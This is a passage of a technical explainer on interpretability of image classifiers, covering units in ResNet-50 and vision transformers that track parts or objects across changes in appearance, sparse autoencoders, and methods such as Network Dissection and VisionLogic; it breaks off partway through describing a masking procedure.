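# Units in vision models that keep detecting the same part or object as its appearance changes, in convolutional networks and transformers

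## What it means for a unit to track a part or an object

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "jay", "squirrel" or "church". In between, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. A unit is any one of these numbers that a researcher can read off for any image. Most units have no obvious meaning, but some rise when a particular recognisable thing, such as a bird's beak, is in the picture and stay low when it is absent. A few of those seem to keep responding however the thing looks.

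Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, describe a unit that tracks birds' heads in ResNet-50, a widely used network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The unit is number 1890 of the 2,048 in the last layer before the class scores. It was active whether the head faced the camera or appeared from the side. They tied the unit to the head by masking regions of each picture and checking which masks switched it off. Their figure shows three pictures for each unit, though they write that many more examples support each judgement.

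Unit 1890 may still be sensitive to viewpoint. "Active" here means that its value passed a threshold, so its response could have fallen by half between the front and side views and still counted as active. The pictures also show different birds against different backgrounds, so viewpoint is not the only thing that varies between them.

The other open question is whether transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks like ResNet-50, also have such units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) casts doubt on this, arguing that a convolutional network's local filters naturally detect visual concepts, whereas a vision transformer spreads information across its whole internal state, which makes single concepts hard to isolate. Yet Geng and colleagues report that, given the same image, both kinds of network have units for the same concepts. Part of the disagreement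 arises because "unit" means different things in the two designs.

### How a convolutional network computes a channel

A convolutional network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. The sums from all positions form a feature map, which shows roughly where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. A layer has many filters, and each filter's feature map is one channel of that layer. Filters in the next layer run over all of these channels at once, so they can match arrangements of earlier patterns, such as a curve beside a patch of feathers. After most convolutions, the network applies a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero.

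*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the ResNet family. ResNet-50 starts with 64 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, and ends with 2,048 channels on a grid of 7 by 7 positions. The family's distinctive feature is a shortcut around each block of two or three layers. The block computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x, so a late channel is a sum of contributions from several blocks rather than the output of one filter.

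The network then averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions. Call the average for channel j z(j). A final linear layer turns the averages into a score for each class k:

score(k) = b(k) + W(k, 1)·z(1) + W(k, 2)·z(2) + … + W(k, 2048)·z(2048)

Here b(k) is a constant for class k, and the learned weight W(k, j) sets how much channel j counts for or against that class. Unit 1890 is z(1890).

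This design gives the final units some tolerance to position before training. If the bird moves left, the activity in the feature map also moves left, and its average over positions hardly changes. The tolerance is imperfect because image borders and pooling steps inside the network can keep the activity from moving exactly with the bird, as *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) points out.

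Networks have no such built-in help with viewpoint. A head in profile is not a shifted copy of a head seen from the front, so one filter template will not fit both, and the network has to learn to connect the two views. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one way this happens in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network. Some units respond to dog heads facing left and others to dog heads facing right, and both kinds feed a later unit that responds to either.

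### How a vision transformer computes a token

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches if each is 16 by 16 pixels. A learned matrix converts the pixels of each patch into a vector, called the patch's token, which has 768 numbers in the smallest version, ViT-Base. The network adds a learned position vector to every token and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

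The 197 tokens then go through twelve layers, each with two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. From every token the network computes three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. For tokens i and j, the weight a(i, j) says how much of token j's value goes into token i:

a(i, j) = softmax over j of [ q(i)·k(j) / √d ]

Here d is the length of the short vectors, and the softmax makes the weights for each i positive, with a sum of one. Token i receives the weighted sum of all the values. ViT-Base runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer. The second step is the MLP, a small two-layer network with 3,072 hidden neurons that processes each token separately.

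Each step adds its result to the token's current value instead of overwriting it, much as a ResNet shortcut does. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the class token and computes the class scores from it, using a single linear layer in the fine-tuned model. The patch tokens don't feed into the scores directly, so information about the bird's head in patch 80 affects the scores only if attention has carried it into the class token.

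Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress how little of the vision transformer's design is specific to images. A convolutional network has locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image built into every layer. In the transformer, only the MLP step treats all positions alike, attention can span the whole image from the first layer on, and the position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours. The trained models learned some of this structure. Nearby patches had similar position vectors, and some heads in the lowest layers attended to a small neighbourhood, rather like early convolutional filters, while others attended to most of the image.

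### Where each design offers a unit

In a convolutional network, the obvious choices for a unit are a channel at one position or the same channel averaged over all positions. A channel at one position carries information about location, most of which is lost in an averaged channel such as unit 1890.

The closest match in ViT-Base is one of the 768 numbers in the final class token, since these also feed a linear layer that produces the scores. Geng and colleagues compare the two architectures at this point. One can also look at the 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 hidden neurons of the MLPs, each with a separate value for every token, or at the patch tokens, which keep a link to a region of the image.

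The final units in ResNet-50 cannot be negative, because a ReLU is applied to each channel separately just before the averaging. The numbers in a class token can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so Geng and colleagues treat the two signs of each number as separate features. No step like the ReLU acts on each number in the residual stream separately, so there is less reason to expect a concept to line up with one of the 768 numbers than with some mixture of them.

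In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that the basic elements of a network are, in general, directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is just the most convenient direction to try. Other directions can be found with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set. Each feature also counts as a unit, because its strength is one number per image or per token. So a failed search for bird's-head units among the 768 numbers of a class token would not show that the transformer lacks them, since they may lie along other directions.

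### Concepts, selectivity, invariance and equivariance

A *concept* is a visual category that people can recognise and name, such as "fox's ears". *Selectivity* is how much more strongly a unit responds to its preferred concept than to others. For example, a unit whose response averages 5 on pictures with fox's ears and 0.5 on everything else is highly selective.

A unit's *invariance* is how little its response to its preferred concept changes when something else varies. A church unit that gives the same value for a red church and a grey one is invariant to colour. The word means little unless one names what varies. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues open *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* by complaining that people often call a model "invariant", but the meaning depends strongly on the context.

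*Equivariance* means that a change in the image changes the responses predictably. In symbols, f(g·x) = g·f(x), which means that transforming the image x by g and then computing the responses f gives the same result as computing the responses first and then rearranging them to match. The standard example is InceptionV1's family of ten curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. As a curve rotates, activity passes from one detector to the next.

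Curve detectors also show that a unit can be invariant to some changes but not others. *Curve Detectors* reports that these units are largely invariant to colour, brightness and texture, but a single detector is not at all invariant to orientation. Only the family as a whole handles rotation, by equivariance, meaning that different detectors in the family respond as a curve rotates.

A *polysemantic unit* responds to two or more unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues give the example of an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they argue that these share no hidden common feature. The images they generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

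Unit 1878 in ResNet-50 is a less clear case. It responds to both fox's ears and church tops, and Geng and colleagues suggest that their shared triangular shape may be the reason. If they are right, the unit may have a single concept, something like "pointed triangle", for which English has no everyday noun. They also report that the unit responds to church tops of varying form, size and angle, but a plain triangle detector would show the same invariance without representing churches.

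### Why selectivity and invariance need separate tests

Four imaginary units respond to three sorts of picture as follows. Selectivity here is the average response to the two bird's heads minus the response to other pictures.

| Unit | Bird's head, front | Bird's head, side | Other pictures | Selectivity | Change with viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always on | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
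| Profile detector | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Bird's-head detector | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The unit that is always off is perfectly invariant to viewpoint and everything else, but it is useless. The last column alone cannot distinguish it from the bird's-head detector. The profile detector has the opposite fault. It responds only to birds' heads, so a researcher who happened to collect only side views would record it as a success. To claim that a unit tracks birds' heads, a researcher must find both a low number in the last column and a high number in the column before it.

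Recordings from human brains include units whose selectivity for a picture does not carry over to the written name of what it shows. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown. Of these, 86 also responded to the matching written name, and the other 228 did not.

### The origin of the idea in neuroscience

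The best-known evidence for units of this kind comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005). The researchers recorded from 993 units in eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their seizures. Some units were single neurons, and others were small groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied pictures of the same person, animal, building or object. One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name.

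Their score combined selectivity and invariance in one number. To compute it, they lowered a threshold on the firing rate and, at each setting, plotted the share of the target person's pictures that exceeded it against the share of all other pictures that did. The area under this curve is 1 if every picture of the person produces a higher firing rate than every other picture. It is about 0.5 if the unit responds no differently to the person, or never fires. To count as invariant, a unit needed a larger area for the person than for each of 99 groups of pictures drawn at random. The 51 units had a median area of 0.94.

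Such findings revived an old dispute over "grandmother cells", a name that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin coined in the 1960s for hypothetical neurons that respond to one familiar person. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that the brain uses such cells widely. But one of its examples, a neuron that fired for Oprah Winfrey's face, written name and spoken name, also fired, more weakly, for Whoopi Goldberg. The Aniston neuron, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts, also responded to a picture of her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. Quian Quiroga and colleagues declined to claim that each neuron responds to only one person. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. They also had only about half an hour per session and fewer than 90 pictures on average. If each neuron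 responded to a single thing, they would have had a tiny chance of including that thing among so few pictures. Yet they repeatedly found pictures that triggered a response, which suggests that each neuron responds to several things, most of which they never showed. Researchers who study an image classifier can test this more thoroughly, since they can run all 50,000 of ImageNet's validation pictures through the network and record every unit's response to each one.

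## Choosing which units to examine

Before running 50,000 pictures through a network, a researcher has to decide which units to record. This choice can determine whether the researcher finds a detector, because one set of units in a layer can include a clean bird's-head detector while another set in the same layer has nothing like it.

### The candidates

In ResNet-50, the obvious units to examine are the final channels, either before or after the network averages each one across positions. Averaging discards location, but it gives each number a simple, known effect on the decision. If z(1890) is 2 for a picture and its weight for "jay" is 0.3, the unit adds 0.6 to the jay score. Averaging also weakens the signal from small objects and parts. If a distant bird's head produces a response of 9.8 at one position and zero at the other 48, the average is 0.2, the same as for a response of 0.2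 at every position.

In ViT-Base, a concept is more likely to line up with a single MLP neuron than with a single number in the final class token, because each neuron's value passes separately through a nonlinear function. Unlike all of these units, SAE features exist only after someone trains an SAE, so what they show depends on the SAE as well as on the model.

| Candidate | Number | Keeps location? | Route to the class scores | Main weakness |
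|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last channel maps, ResNet-50 | 2,048 maps of 49 positions | Roughly | Averaging, then one weight per class | Often polysemantic |
| Averaged channels, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | No | One weight per class | Often polysemantic, and small objects fade |
| Final class token, ViT-Base | 768 | No | Rescaling, then one weight per class | Little reason to match concepts |
| MLP neurons, ViT-Base | 36,864 | Yes, one value per token | Mostly through later layers | Often polysemantic |
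| SAE features | Chosen by the researcher, often thousands per layer | Yes, if computed on patch tokens | Depends on the layer | Depend on the SAE's settings |

### Why raw neurons mix concepts

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A layer with 768 numbers can have only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. Any one picture contains only a few of the things a model can recognise, so thousands of concepts can each have a direction and seldom interfere. With more concepts than neurons, most neurons have to help represent several concepts.

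Imagine a layer with two neurons and three concepts, where each concept pushes the neurons in these proportions:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wheel | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Stripes | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to beaks and wheels. Neuron 2 responds to stripes and, less strongly, to beaks. The layer represents beaks as a high value on both neurons at once, although neither neuron is a beak detector on its own.

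Neurons can also become polysemantic by accident. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that this may happen even in a network with random weights, and uses "superposition" only for a property of a whole layer. So a neuron that responds to both cats and cars does not prove that its layer represents more concepts than it has neurons.

### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

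An SAE is designed to recover the rows of a table like the one above from the activations alone. It is a form of sparse dictionary learning, an older family of methods that write a signal as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the older methods usually run a separate search for every input, which is too slow for large models. An SAE replaces this search with a single pass through a learned encoder.

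The TopK version takes a vector x of d activations and produces a vector z of f feature strengths, where f is usually several times d:

z = TopK( W_enc (x − b) )

x̂ = W_dec z + b

1. Subtract b, a learned offset.
2. Multiply by the encoder matrix W_enc, which has one row per feature. This gives every feature a score.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply by the decoder matrix W_dec, whose columns are the features' directions, and add b back. The result x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x.

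Suppose an SAE for the two-neuron layer has learned the three directions in the table, with b = (1, 1) and k = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder, though real SAEs can learn different ones. A picture of a bird gives x = (5.2, 3.9), and subtracting b leaves (4.2, 2.9). The scores are:

- beak: 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 2.9 = 5.1
- wheel: 0.8 × 4.2 − 0.6 × 2.9 = 1.62
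- stripes: 0 × 4.2 + 1 × 2.9 = 2.9

TopK keeps only the beak feature, so z = (5.1, 0, 0). Decoding gives 5.1 × (0.8, 0.6) + (1, 1) = (5.08, 4.06), with a squared error of 0.04 relative to x. A picture of a car with x = (5, −2) gives z = (0, 5, 0). Neuron 1 has nearly the same value for the bird (5.2) and the car (5), but the features separate them completely. Without the TopK step, the stripes feature would be 2.9 for a bird that has no stripes.

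Training adjusts the two matrices and b, without using labels, to make the squared error small over many activations. Researchers hope that the directions that best reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time are also ones that people recognise. Some features may never enter the top k. Researchers call these "dead" and commonly add a second, smaller loss that trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed.

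### Ratings of 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) tests whether that hope holds across all layers of three transformers: a ViT-Base trained on labelled pictures, CLIP, trained to match pictures to captions, and DINOv2, trained on pictures alone. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at each layer and kept only those that left less than 15% of the activations unexplained, measured by squared error.

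To compare features with neurons, the researchers drew 640 visualisations per layer at random from a mix of the two. They rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing whether it showed a neuron or a feature. They also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge, who each spent about two hours rating, because people who work on SAEs may see patterns where others don't. Both groups rated features well above neurons in every layer.

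Scores were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Middle-layer features often represented things that take effort to recognise, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point, so low scores there may be due as much to raters' impatience as to the features themselves.

They then labelled 200 features per layer in each model by hand, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked the labels. Colours and lines dominated the early layers, while objects and their parts, such as animals' foreheads, became common in later ones. Their categories included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", so training an SAE does not guarantee features with a single, clear meaning. Many early features fire on a single patch, and the pictures that activate them look unrelated until someone marks the patch, so a researcher who looked only at whole pictures could discard good units.

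These ratings record whether a person can see a common theme in the images that activate a unit most strongly. They do not test invariance, so a unit that responded only to beaks in left profile could still get the top rating.

### A score for how focused a unit is

At the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a formula to do the rater's job. It asks whether the pictures that excite a unit resemble one another. Let a(n) be the unit's activation on picture n, rescaled so that its lowest value over all pictures is 0 and its highest is 1. Let s(n, m) be the similarity of pictures n and m according to a separate vision model, usually DINOv2. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of different pictures, weighted by how strongly both excite the unit:

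MS = Σ a(n)·a(m)·s(n, m) / Σ a(n)·a(m)

A study with 71 people tested whether the score matches human judgement. In each of 1,000 comparisons, participants saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on the same thing. Each comparison received three answers, and the majority answer counted. It agreed with the score in 82.8% of comparisons. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and it reached 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

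In the last layer of CLIP ViT-L, a larger version of CLIP, the best raw neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored 0.57 or 0.82, depending on the type of SAE, even when the SAE had only as many features as the layer had neurons. Matching the sizes makes the comparison fairest, because a wider SAE has more chances to produce one outstanding feature. Typical features scored much lower, and an appendix to *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives averages between 0.12 and 0.23 for that layer.

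The raw neurons' scores average 0.0135 in every layer tested, with hardly any spread, probably because of the rescaling. For example, a neuron's rescaled value might be 1 on 50 pictures of beaks, 0 on a single picture and 0.5 on the remaining 49,949. The beak pictures form 1,225 pairs with a weight of 1 each, but the pictures at 0.5 form more than a billion pairs with a weight of 0.25 each, so the score is close to the average similarity of any two pictures. A score of 0.01 therefore does not show that a raw neuron's top pictures are unrelated. SAE features don't have this problem because TopK sets them to exactly zero on most pictures.

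The "neurons" in this comparison are also single coordinates of the class token, the raw units we have the least reason to expect to match concepts. Pach and colleagues did not test MLP neurons. The blind ratings in the 6,600-feature survey are better evidence that SAE features are cleaner than raw neurons, because the raters judged the top pictures directly.

Another drawback of the score for finding invariant units is that it is highest when the images that activate a feature look alike overall. One top-scoring feature, for example, responds to close-ups of koalas. A beak feature that responded to ducks in water and parrots in trees would score lower, although it would be better at detecting the same part as its appearance changes.

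Pach and colleagues also manually changed features inside LLaVA, a chatbot that uses CLIP to process images. Raising a "pencil" feature turned a requested love poem into one about pencils. In a test with 100 features, the chatbot included the intended concept and still followed its instructions 42.4% of the time, compared with 35.8% for another steering method. Some features that detected a concept had no clear effect on the answers, and one for golden retrievers could make the chatbot mention dogs of any kind.

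### The 32,000 concepts of DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on DINOv2 with 32,000 features, about eight of them active per token. Ordinary SAEs learn inconsistent features from one training run to the next. To make the features more reproducible, they required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which kept the directions close to vectors that the model actually produces. The reconstruction accounted for more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

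Very few of the 32,000 directions lined up with a single neuron. Most were spread over many of the 768 coordinates, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

Some of the features that mattered most for classification were "Elsewhere" concepts, which fire across the picture except on the object itself and stop firing if the object is masked out. Fel and colleagues interpret such a feature as "the object is present, but not here", though they allow that it might instead be evidence about the object spread over its surroundings. A heatmap would mislead in either case, because someone who saw a rabbit feature fire only on the grass would probably label it "grass".

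Their results also raise doubts about treating features as directions at all. The 32,000 directions overlapped more than random ones did, although they should overlap little if each concept had its own nearly perpendicular direction. Some came in pairs pointing opposite ways, like the two ends of one scale. A few features that encoded position were active almost everywhere, which does not fit the idea that only a few features are active at a time.

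Fel and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis with preliminary support, that a token is a sum of several mixtures. A patch of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals close to "rabbit" with a mixture of colours close to "brown". Attention could produce such mixtures, since each head outputs a weighted average of values. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, measured by closeness to the landmark rather than distance along a line. If this is right, an SAE feature's strength only approximately measures whether the concept is present.

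### Does scale make units clearer?

Larger models have more neurons to share among their concepts, which might make their units cleaner. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used raw units from nine models, taking channels from the convolutional networks and neurons from the MLP layers of the transformers. Participants saw nine pictures that excited a unit strongly and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new pictures would excite it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

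The experiment covered 767 units and had more than 1,900 participants. With real photographs as examples, every model scored about 80%. GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, did no worse than a modern network with 89 million. Training on 400 million pictures instead of about one million did not help either.

The 80% also depended on testing people with the pictures that activated a unit most. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for ResNet-50 with new pictures from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, performance fell sharply. People had learned what activated a unit most, but had a poor idea of how it responded to pictures that activated it a little less.

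Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly exciting examples with pictures from the middle of each unit's response range, which carry little information about what the unit detects. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but people still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently by using the least exciting pictures to work out what the unit did not detect. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so the transformer scored about 27 points above its new baseline, compared with about 23 for ResNet-50.

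That reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 had less room to improve because its baseline was only 40 points below a perfect score. Both models gained about the same share of the points available to them, 57 or 58%. The safest reading is that the 2023 data do not show that either model has clearer units.

Colin and colleagues then tested SAE features in six vision transformers. Participants had to click where a feature would fire in a new picture, so they could not choose by elimination. On a scale where 50 is chance, a ViT-Base trained on labelled pictures scored 86. CLIP and the newer DINOv3 scored just under 80, and DINOv2 scored 71. When people described features in words, they were most confident about DINOv2's features, but their descriptions of those features agreed least.

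More capable models did not have clearer SAE features either. Colin and colleagues call capability and interpretability unrelated, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations between interpretability and ImageNet accuracy were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.60, and none was statistically significant. These results could also reflect a real trade-off.

### How the choice can go wrong

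An SAE can split one concept into several features. The TopK rule encourages this, because a single feature for "beak facing left" uses one of the k places, while separate features for "beak" and "facing left" use two. Each of the split features would look sensitive to pose, even if together they covered beaks from every side. Pach and colleagues compared some 12,000 features pair by pair, using each feature's top 16 pictures, and found only 20 pairs that shared more than half their pictures. This rules out widespread duplicates but not splitting, since features for left-facing and right-facing beaks would have different top pictures.

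In a related fault, called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. If the SAE has a feature for flamingos, that feature may also encode "bird's head" whenever a flamingo appears. The general bird's-head feature then doesn't activate on flamingos, so it looks less invariant than the model's own representation is.

The SAE can also miss a concept. In the two-neuron example, suppose a striped bird gives (4, 6) after subtracting b. The beak scores 6.8 and the stripes 6, but with k = 1 the SAE keeps only the beak. A feature at zero therefore doesn't prove that the model didn't represent the concept. Raising k keeps more features but can make them less specific. In one set of SAEs that Pach and colleagues trained on CLIP's last layer, going from k = 1 to k = 50 raised the share of variance explained from 31.3% to 74.9%, but cut the average monosemanticity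 score from 0.37 to 0.07. Even at k = 50, the features left a quarter of the variance unexplained, which could include a small part such as a beak.

Failing to find a unit in one SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it, because another SAE with a different width or k, or even just a different random start, might contain it.

The choice matters most when comparing architectures. If a vision transformer's SAE features are cleaner than ResNet-50's channels, the difference may come from the transformer or from the SAE. The SAE also gives a search for a bird's-head unit more chances to succeed, since Colin and colleagues' study had 7,680 features for a ViT-Base, compared with ResNet-50's 2,048 channels. Using raw units for both models avoids this problem, but superposition may affect one model more than the other. Geng and colleagues' comparison of final-layer units probably puts the transformer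 at a disadvantage in this way, because nothing like a ReLU ties concepts to individual values in its class token. A fairer design would train SAEs on both networks, matched for width, sparsity and reconstruction quality, and also report results for both networks' raw units.

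## Finding what a unit responds to and confirming it

Recording unit 1890's activation on 50,000 pictures produces 50,000 numbers. A researcher then has to find a concept that fits those numbers and show that the unit responds to that concept rather than to something that usually appears with it.

### Labelling by overlap

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming for convolutional networks. They merged several collections of labelled pictures into one, called Broden, which covers objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The procedure treats a channel's activity as a rough outline and compares it with the labelled outlines:

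1. Run every picture through the network and save the channel's feature map.
2. Choose a threshold T that the channel exceeds at 0.5% of positions, counted over all pictures. Each channel has its own T.
3. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the picture, filling in the values between grid positions by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches T. The marked pixels form the mask M.
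5. For each concept, with labelled region L, count the pixels that M and L share and the pixels that lie in either one. Add up both counts over the data set and divide:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

This ratio, the intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues name the channel after the concept with the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

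Suppose the data set has two pictures. In one, the labelled beak covers 6 pixels and the mask covers 8, of which 4 lie on the beak, so the union is 6 + 8 − 4 = 10 pixels. In the other, the bird faces away, so no beak is visible, but the mask still covers 2 pixels. The IoU over both pictures is (4 + 0) / (10 + 2) = 0.33. Without the second picture it would be 0.4, so false alarms lower the score.

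A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it looks because step 2 limits how high the score can go. The mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If birds cover 5% of them, a mask that falls entirely on birds has an IoU of 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, while a mask scattered at random would score about 0.005. Small parts also get low scores. If beaks cover 0.01% of the pixels, even a mask that includes every beak scores at most 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so a good beak detector fails the cut-off. Changing the cut-off altered how many units counted as detectors, but not how the networks ranked.

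With 1,197 concepts to try, some channels could match one by luck. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Each rotated unit is a mixture of the original channels, and the rotation loses no information because a later layer could undo it exactly. If luck explained the matches, the rotated units should have matched about as many concepts as the original channels, but they matched 80% fewer.

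Human raters also looked at 15 highlighted pictures per unit and judged whether the label described most of the highlighted patches. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels people had written. These figures cover only the 194 of 256 units that raters had already found interpretable. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. For example, a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines" was automatically labelled "crosswalk".

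### How much a label depends on the pictures

A different set of pictures might produce a different label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large the error can be by treating the search for a label as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that fits a given concept, whereas labelling looks for a concept that fits a given unit, so the usual limits on overfitting apply to both. For IoU, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score of every candidate concept lies within r of its true value, where

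r = √( ln(2C/δ) / 2n )

Here C is the number of candidate concepts, and n is the number of pictures in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, r is 0.073, which is larger than the 0.04 cut-off itself. Bringing r below 0.04 takes about 3,400 such pictures. If the unit is active in one picture in a thousand and the concept is present in one in a thousand, 50,000 pictures give an n of at most 100, and r is at least 0.23.

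These are worst-case limits, and typical errors should be smaller. They also assume that samples are independent, which may be true of whole pictures but not of neighbouring pixels, so they don't apply directly to Network Dissection's pixel counts. Still, they are a good reason to distrust a fine-grained label based on a few dozen pictures.

Yan and colleagues tested how stable labels are by relabelling units of ResNet-50 on 100 resampled versions of a picture set. Network Dissection gave fairly steady, concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match activations to words without outlines, gave labels that varied more and were sometimes abstract, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is steadier because it uses location.

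Their method can also return a set of labels that contains the right one with a guaranteed probability. The guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin, which is a strong assumption for a unit that responds to something like "pointed triangle". "Faithful" in their title means that the label's true similarity to the unit is high, not that the concept causes the response.

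### Why overlap is only correlation

Yan and colleagues give the example of a chest X-ray model with a neuron that seems to represent lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If most of the sick patients in the data came from that hospital, the label "lung opacity" would score well. Resampling the same images would not reveal the mistake, because every resample would contain the same correlation.

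It is especially hard to tell which part of an object a unit responds to, because parts come attached to other parts. A bird's beak, for example, is almost always next to an eye. In ResNet-50's last feature maps, each of the 7 by 7 positions corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant bird's beak and eye can easily share a block. The mask shows where the channel's value is high, but that value depends on pixels from a much wider area. The "Elsewhere" features in DINOv2, which fire around an object but not on it, are an extreme case.

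Overlap also does not show whether the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* by setting units' outputs to zero in VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to classify scenes. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four, out of 512 in the layer, cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The network therefore relies on these units to recognize ski resorts, but showing that the "snow" unit responds to snow rather than to, say, large white areas requires changing the image.

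### From a unit to a predicate

VisionLogic, which Geng and colleagues used to link unit 1890 to birds' heads, changes the image. It first turns units in the last layer into predicates, which are true-or-false statements of the form "this unit's value is above its threshold".

In the current version, the threshold depends on which units help decide each picture's class. Unit j adds W(k, j)·z(j) to the score of class k. For a picture that the network calls a jay, Geng and colleagues sort the units by how much they add to the jay score. They start with only the constants b(k), then add the units back one at a time in that order, updating the scores of all classes, and stop as soon as "jay" has the highest score. The units added up to that point are the *selected* ones.

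Suppose the constants are zero and three units add 2.0, 1.5 and 0.4 to the jay score and 2.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the magpie score. With only the first unit, the magpie leads by 2.2 to 2.0. With the first two, the jay leads by 3.5 to 2.5, so the procedure stops with two selected units. In ResNet-50, the median picture needs only one.

The threshold for a unit in the jay class is its lowest value among the training pictures of jays for which it was selected. If it was selected for three pictures, with values of 0.9, 1.4 and 2.6, the threshold is 0.9. The predicate is true, or active, for any picture that the network classifies as a jay and in which the unit reaches 0.9. For negative values in a vision transformer, the threshold is instead the selected value closest to zero, and the unit's value must be at or below it for the predicate to be active.

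Geng and colleagues give a unit a separate threshold for each class it is selected for, because a polysemantic unit may represent different things in different classes. As a result, "active" can mean a value above 0.9 for jays and above 0.3 for vultures, which makes it harder to say that the unit responds equally to both.

### Removing regions until the predicate switches off

To find out which part of a picture keeps a predicate active, Geng and colleagues blur regions and recompute the unit:

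1. Compute a heatmap of the positions that most raise the unit's value, using a gradient-based method called Grad-CAM.
2. Draw boxes around all areas where the heatmap reaches at least 60% of its maximum.
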